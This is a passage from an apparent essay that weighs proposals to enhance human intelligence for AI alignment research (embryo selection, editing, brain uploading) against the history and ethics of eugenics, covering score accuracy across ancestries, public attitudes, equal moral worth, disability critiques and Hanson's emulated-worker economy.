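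Herasight reports a smaller loss for its intelligence score. The score's effect in Hispanic children was 89 per cent of its effect in European Americans, compared with 66 per cent in African American children and 59 per cent in East Asian American children. The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 136 children. The expected gain shrinks in the same proportion, so if a couple of European ancestry could expect seven points, an African American couple could expect about 4.6 for the same fee.

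For now, the service works best for the people the old eugenicists usually favoured. The companies did not necessarily intend this, and larger and more varied studies should narrow the gap. A voucher like the one Benson-Tilsen proposes would help people pay for the service but would not make the scores more accurate. The scores are also useless for comparing the innate intelligence of different races, because a difference in average scores may only reflect which markers work in which group.

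The effect on society would still be very small at present. IVF accounts for 2 to 3 per cent of American births, so if every one of those babies gained seven points, the national average would rise by about a fifth of a point. Fears of a separate genetic upper class are therefore about later technologies, or about privileged families using selection for many generations.

### Would people use it?

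Michelle Meyer and colleagues surveyed more than 6,800 Americans for a 2023 article in *Science*, "Public views on polygenic screening of embryos". They asked people to imagine that they were already having IVF and could use a free, safe service to raise their child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges by two percentage points. Of those asked, 38 per cent said they were more likely than not to use embryo screening, compared with 28 per cent for gene editing and 68 per cent for a course to prepare the child for the entrance exam.

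The researchers also told some people that 10 per cent of others in their position used the service, and told the rest that 90 per cent did. People who heard the higher figure were more willing to use it. This gives some experimental support to Duster's warning about social pressure. But the question described a free service, and many might decide differently if they had to pay.

### Too late for a short delay

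A child born from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 will arrive in 2027. If they go to university at the usual age, they will graduate in about 2049 and might finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. He sought a delay of "an extra year or two", by the end of which the child would be a toddler.

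Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop first, but even a 25-year halt would be long enough only for the selection that companies sell today, which falls far short of producing the abilities they are asking for. With editing or repeated selection, the wait of more than twenty years starts only when somebody makes the method work. If that took until 2040, the first researchers would begin their careers in the 2060s.

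The critics are right that selection is expensive, oversold and less useful to people without European ancestry. But the genetic scores it relies on are not pure pseudoscience, because they predict differences between siblings who grew up together. Proponents can fairly say that choosing among embryos would probably raise a child's expected IQ by a few points, and that the scores have improved since 2019. They have no evidence yet that any genetic method can produce a person more able than von Neumann.

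## When does choosing people for their ability become ranking their worth?

A hospital that picks its best surgeon for a difficult operation has ranked its surgeons by skill, but it has not decided that the others matter less. If a surgeon it passed over falls ill, she has the same claim to treatment as the one it chose. Supporters of enhancement-first proposals need this distinction to argue that finding or producing people who can do the very hard job of alignment implies nothing about the value of everyone else. Critics answer that eugenicists also began by judging ability.

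### Equal worth and unequal ability

According to the principle of equal moral worth, every person's life and interests count as much as anyone else's, whatever that person can do. John Stuart Mill credited Bentham with a short version, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". The principle allows entrance exams, prizes and higher pay for scarce skills. It also allows a health service to vaccinate nurses before librarians during an epidemic, because nurses will treat patients. That priority comes from the job, so a nurse who retires loses it. The principle forbids treating a nurse's pain as more important than a librarian's on the grounds that nurses are better people.

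People differ in almost every ability, so philosophers have to explain what makes them equal. John Rawls compared equality to lying inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre, but all of them are equally inside. He thought that anyone with a minimal capacity for a sense of justice deserved equal justice, and that having more of it did not entitle a person to more. On this view, a person seven standard deviations above average in intelligence would have the same moral status as everyone else. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has used similar reasoning to argue that enhancement would not create a higher class of persons.

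Some people may fall below any such threshold. Robert Wilson, in *Eugenics, Disability, and Bioethics* (2020), describes a tradition running through John Locke that makes personhood depend on mental capacities such as remembering and planning. By that standard, people with severe cognitive disabilities may have a lower moral status than others. The philosopher Eva Kittay objects that this gives them the same status as animals with similar capacities. Anyone who bases moral status on intelligence has already tied worth to ability, and would have to explain why much cleverer people could not one day set the threshold above the rest of us.

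### How judgements of ability turned into judgements of worth

Eugenicists went from judging people's ability to ranking their worth in four steps. They put everyone on one scale, trusted their measurements, blamed low scores on heredity, and justified taking action by claiming that people with low scores were a burden on society.

Galton supplied a scale for ranking people. Wilson finds in his work the idea that people differ in "reproductive value", meaning how much their heredity would contribute to later generations. Laughlin, who drafted the model sterilisation law, turned this into an official category, the "socially inadequate person". He meant someone who, compared with normal people, chronically failed to be a useful member of organised society. He put both a blind piano tuner and a burglar in this category, and he also wanted to sterilise immigrants who might have socially inadequate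 children. A surgical exam, by contrast, measures how well someone operates, not how useful they are in general.

Officials then trusted tests to place people on the scale. The Canadian province of Alberta ran a sterilisation programme from 1928 to 1972. In 1959 it sterilised a teenager named Leilani Muir, who had scored 64 on an IQ test, below the cut-off of 70. She later scored 89, within the normal range, and won a lawsuit against the province in 1996. The test score made the decision look scientific, but even a correct score below 70 would not have justified the operation.

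Heredity made the scores seem permanent. A family that is poor because wages are low has a complaint against its employers or its government, but people who blame the family's "blood" are more likely to see it as a burden that its children will pass on. *The problem with reproductive freedom* (Cavaliere, 2019) describes how this view of heredity reinforced existing racist, sexist and ableist beliefs. It draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argues that people take weak evidence too seriously when it fits a common prejudice. Findings that fit the prejudice make life worse for the people they concern, while contrary findings do little to help them. Kitcher therefore wants higher standards of evidence when the stakes are this high.

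Appeals to social cost completed the shift from choosing people for their ability to ranking their worth. According to an essay published by Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation, eugenically minded biologists studied diabetes and epilepsy partly because of what they cost society, and gave still more attention to traits they associated with crime and poverty. Cavaliere argues that beliefs about people's economic worth became beliefs about their moral worth. In *The Secret History of the Dismal Science*, the economists Levy and Peart argue that eugenicists abandoned both the golden rule and the greatest-happiness principle in favour of making better people. The greatest-happiness principle included a poor woman's happiness in the total, but eugenicists saw her mainly as a source of good or bad stock.

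People can judge ability without taking all these steps. Schools have tested children for more than a century, and most teachers don't conclude that the weaker pupils matter less. But some writers do take many of the steps. Cavaliere quotes Anomaly's statement that some people "represent a net cost to their society, or to the world". In *Defending eugenics*, Anomaly calls the moral foundations of *Buck v. Bell* "defensible", though he admits that the evidence was flimsy. On his charitable reading, the state may sterilise people who cannot make competent choices if the operation involves little pain or danger, and if it either benefits them or prevents children who would probably do significant harm to others. This relies on officials to judge who is incompetent, and they misjudged Carrie Buck. Anomaly does urge caution about giving the state power over reproduction, because officials may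 lack information and have bad incentives.

Plans to enhance people for alignment research share some of this pattern. Many use general intelligence as the scale, a genetic score as the measure, and heredity as the means of change. They differ at the last step, and the difference is large for people who would score badly. Supporters justify the plans by the benefit of adding very able people, not by the burden of anyone else.

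High stakes can still lead people back to ranking one another's worth. If one more researcher reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion, she would save eight lives on average in a population of eight billion. That number measures how useful her work is, much as a count of successful operations does for a surgeon. It becomes a judgement of worth when people use it to decide whose safety matters. The LessWrong dialogue about upgrading the AI safety community came close to this when one speaker wanted committed effective altruists to test brain treatments before the most valued researchers used them. Giving nurses a vaccine first also protects useful people, but it doesn't ask anyone less useful to be a test subject for them.

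### Five accounts of what was wrong with eugenics

The bioethicist Daniel Wikler tried to find a wrong in the doctrine of eugenics itself. Wikler (1999), in *Can we learn from eugenics?*, examined four candidates and rejected them all, concluding that the real challenge was to achieve social justice. He developed the analysis with Buchanan, Dan Brock and Norman Daniels in their book *From Chance to Choice* (2000). The five accounts they considered say that eugenicists did wrong by:

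1. replacing people with supposedly better ones instead of helping people who already existed;
2. imposing one ideal of a good human being, although people reasonably value different things;
3. violating reproductive freedom;
4. giving the state control over reproduction;
5. distributing the burdens and benefits unjustly.

Wikler and his colleagues rejected the first four because they thought none of them explains what is wrong with every kind of eugenics. They did not excuse forced sterilisation.

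There are good reasons to doubt the usual explanations of what was wrong with eugenics. Choosing to have one child instead of another can be harmless. Suppose a woman in Brazil waited for the Zika epidemic that began in 2015 to end before she conceived. She would have had a different child, with a lower risk of brain damage, and nobody would have a complaint. People disagree about the ideal human being, but hardly anyone wants their child to have Tay-Sachs disease. Some eugenicists opposed force, and others acted without the state. Governments also run vaccination campaigns to improve a population's health, and Cavaliere reports that *From Chance to Choice* did not treat a social goal as suspect in itself.

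They thought the most general problem with eugenics was that it harmed some people for the benefit of others. Eugenicists promised society a healthier and abler population, but the poor and disabled people whose genes they did not want lost their freedom, their fertility and sometimes their lives.

The five accounts give different results for the three kinds of people whom enhancement-first proposals would affect:

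| Possible wrong | Consenting adult | Future child | Copied person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing people instead of helping them | No | Yes for embryo selection, less clearly for editing | Possibly, if copies take other people's places |
| Denying that people value different things | Small risk | Depends on whether parents or funders set the goals | High risk |
| Violating reproductive freedom | No | Not if parents can refuse | Unsettled |
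| State control | Only in a government programme | Not in the present American market | Depends on who controls the computers |
| Unjust burdens and benefits | Possible | Serious risk | Serious risk |

Enhancing an adult volunteer is the easiest case to defend because the treatment is meant to help her. A funder who pays only for enhancements useful in alignment research does not deny that other lives are good, just as a funder of medical scholarships does not deny that musicians' lives are good. Justice is a concern because volunteers would take the medical risks while everyone else shared the benefits. That can be fair if the volunteers know the risks, receive care when something goes wrong, and were not chosen because they seemed expendable.

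Embryo selection replaces one possible child with another. The Zika example suggests that this need not be wrong, but replacement makes the question of justice harder. The chosen child is no better off for having been selected, because she would not otherwise have existed (the non-identity problem). Most of the benefit proponents hope for would go to other people, while she would live with any harmful side effects of the chosen genes. Caplan, McGee and Magnus (1999), in *What is immoral about eugenics?*, defend parents' free choices as long as those choices do not disempower or disadvantage the child. Funders who valued her mainly as a future researcher could easily overlook that condition. The cost of the service and its less accurate predictions for people of many ancestries would also keep some families from benefiting.

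Copying raises questions that the older accounts did not have to answer. If digital people reproduce by copying themselves, does reproductive freedom include a right to make unlimited copies? It should at least include a right to stop others from copying you. The fourth account is too narrow here because a private company could have more power over copies than any eugenics office had over families. The company could pause, alter or delete them without a government's help. The danger to plural values is also greater, since each copy begins with the same opinions.

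The account based on justice also has a weakness: people can have good reason to object even when burdens and benefits are equal. For example, a government might officially declare one group inferior but give its members the same money, medical care and legal rights as everyone else. *Looking into the shadow*, a 2018 paper by Cavaliere, finds that scholars who see a continuity between eugenics and current reproductive medicine care less about coercion than about discriminatory attitudes and values. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* names two major evils of eugenics: compulsion and the implication that less healthy people's lives have less value.

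Supporters of the justice account can answer, following Rawls, that respect is one of the benefits a just society shares fairly. But they then need a way to tell when a choice about genes denies someone respect, and disabled writers have written the most about this question.

### The disability critique

In "The Case for Conserving Disability" (2012), the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson criticises what she calls "eugenic logic", the belief that the world would be better if we could eliminate disability. She argues that disabled people's lives are a source of stories, knowledge and moral insight that others would lose if disability disappeared. For example, people who cannot control their bodies as they would like may understand better than others how little anyone can control the future.

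In his 2018 book *The Eugenic Mind Project*, Wilson argues that eugenics survives in the habit of dividing people into better and worse sorts, and that people who lived through eugenics can see this more clearly than philosophers who know it only from books. Many people sterilised in Alberta are still part of the disability community there. When a bioethicist tells them that a better eugenics is possible, they take this as another plan for a world without people like them.

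Critics often put this in the form of the "expressivist" objection to prenatal testing. In Wilson's version, it has three premises:

1. Doctors use prenatal tests mainly to detect fetuses likely to have an impairment.
2. People generally expect parents to end the pregnancy when a test finds one.
3. That expectation implies that a fetus with the impairment is not worth carrying to term.

The critics conclude that the practice expresses a strongly negative view of people who live with the same impairment.

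The best reply distinguishes the value of a trait from the value of the person who has it. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock points out that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida does not devalue people with spina bifida. Wilkinson and Garrard (2013), in *Eugenics and the Ethics of Selective Reproduction*, accept that disabled and non-disabled people have equal value, but deny that disability and non-disability have equal value. If sight were no better than blindness, a health service would have no reason to treat people who were losing their sight.

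Wilkinson and Garrard also argue that the preference for fewer impairments does not single out disabled people. Suppose your mother could have had another child who was kinder, cleverer and less prone to back pain than you. By the same reasoning she should have had that child, but that wouldn't entitle anyone to treat you worse now that you exist. Veit and colleagues write in "Can 'eugenics' be defended?" that one of them has type 1 diabetes. He supports efforts to prevent the condition, even though its disappearance in new generations would deprive him of the fellowship of others who have it and reduce the incentive to improve its treatment.

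Wilson thinks folic acid is a poor comparison, because taking it shows only that a woman would prefer her child not to have spina bifida, whereas someone who ends a wanted pregnancy treats the trait as a sufficient reason not to have that child. The disability scholar Adrienne Asch, who was blind, found it demoralising that society preferred to detect and abort disabled fetuses instead of spending the money to make ordinary life easier for disabled people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguished between a woman who does not want any child and one who wants a child but rejects this particular one.

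The reply shows that valuing a trait less does not logically require valuing a person less, but not that people keep the two apart in practice. Wilkinson and Garrard concede that parents who would rather have no child than a disabled one may, depending on their reasons, imply that the world is better without disabled people. They also accept that if there were fewer disabled people, society might spend less on accessible buildings and services. They consider this a reason against selection, though not usually a decisive one.

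John Harris draws the line differently. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, he thinks eugenics goes wrong when it says that the "genetically weak" should not reproduce. He would instead discourage everyone from having a child whose genes would significantly harm it. His rule is based on the child's suffering, not the parents' quality. It would still affect carriers of serious disorders much more than other people, but it would give them a reason to accept help in having a healthy child, whereas Laughlin's law would have sterilised many of them.

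People with intellectual disabilities have reason to worry when influential writers describe a lack of intelligence as humanity's main problem. Eugenicists treated low intelligence as the central defect, and Wilson points out that "feeble-mindedness" was among the most common grounds for sterilisation in North America. Selection for intelligence does seem less insulting than a test aimed at Down syndrome, because almost everyone would fall short of the target, but Yudkowsky added to the worry by comparing ordinary children with a "crippled" child. Proponents could reduce it by saying that they want more people who can do one urgent task, and by never describing other people's children as failures.

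### If employers copied the most productive people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict what would happen if companies could emulate human brains before they had any other AI as capable as a human. He calls the emulated people "ems". He presents the book as a forecast and not as a plan. Part of his argument goes like this:

1. Today the best programmer in the world can fill only one job, so companies also hire the second-best and the ten-thousandth-best.
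2. If companies could copy people, they could fill every programming job with the best one.
3. Copies would compete for work until wages fell close to the cost of running an em on a computer. Anyone noticeably less productive would then be unable to earn enough to keep running.
4. Most of the em population would eventually descend from a few hundred people.

If there were 500 of these originals among eight billion humans, or one in 16 million, a population of a billion ems would include an average of two million copies of each original. A small difference in productivity could determine whether someone had two million copies or none.

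Hanson expects biological humans to lose their jobs, although those who owned shares or land might live very well from their investments. Nobody would stop them having children. No committee would choose the originals, as one would have for Muller's sperm bank, and employers could simply be trying to keep costs down.

Making more copies of the people employers value most would still be selection by perceived worth, though not necessarily a judgement of moral worth. A football club can pay a striker a hundred times a nurse's wage without thinking that he matters more. But a nurse's low wage doesn't determine whether people like her exist, whereas an em (an emulated person) who earned too little might lose the computer that keeps it alive. Employers could therefore believe that everyone has equal worth and still create a world in which people exist only while they are useful.

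Hanson also expects ems to make short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower life. The original might think of this as losing an afternoon's memories, but the spur might disagree once its work was done.

Counting everyone equally does not solve the problem of power. If each copy had a vote, 500 originals could control an election through copies who shared their values. If all the copies of one original shared a single vote, each would have one two-millionth of an ordinary person's say. A better solution would be to limit the number of copies in advance, but companies competing fiercely would have a strong reason to move to a country without the limit.

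Copying a team of alignment researchers would not have to lead to Hanson's world. The organisers could copy a small and varied group for a fixed period, and guarantee every copy a place to live afterwards. They would then have to keep paying for computers to run copies that did no useful work, an expense the competitors in Hanson's economy could not afford.

### What separates choosing for a task from ranking people

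The hospital's choice of surgeon is acceptable largely because it selects for the skill the job requires. If a surgical exam failed to predict how patients fared, the hospital ought to stop using it. Yudkowsky and Soares partly follow this model on the If Anyone Builds It website, where they say that researchers would need only enough enhancement to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen wants to enhance general cognitive ability, which may help with alignment but is also easy to use as a measure of people in any other setting. The proposal to choose researchers for uploading by "philosophical competence" has a more serious problem. The first copies would help to shape a whole society's culture and rules, so choosing them means judging who should lead everyone else.

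It also matters who chooses. When many people choose independently and for different reasons, no single idea of human quality can easily dominate. Benson-Tilsen is the clearest on this point, leaving the decision to parents in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say who would pick their team. In the uploading proposal, which has a self-nominated researcher, the people choosing would select themselves. Independent choice is not enough, though, because Hanson's employers would choose separately but competition would push them all towards the same few hundred people.

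People who are not chosen also need to keep their standing. Cavaliere describes an analogy by Buchanan in which half of a group wants to play bridge and the other half can only manage Go Fish, a simple children's card game. Choosing bridge would leave half the group unable to take part properly, while choosing Go Fish would make the others give up the game they wanted. Societies make similar choices, and someone who cannot read is at a much greater disadvantage in an office than on a medieval farm. Enhanced people might gradually make work and politics too complicated for everyone else without thinking themselves superior.

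Equal votes would help less if most voters could no longer understand what they were voting on. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say whether ordinary people could overrule the institution that would employ their enhanced researchers. Benson-Tilsen's rules protect parents who decline enhancement better than they protect those parents' children, who may have to compete with enhanced people.

Finally, those who are not chosen should share in what the chosen achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer on survival, because enhanced researchers who prevented extinction would save people who could never have joined the team. But an aligned superintelligence might also produce enormous wealth and much longer lives, which its controllers could keep for themselves. Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement itself to be widely available. The uploading proposal might eventually include everyone, but the last people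 to be uploaded would have to live under rules that the first few batches had made.
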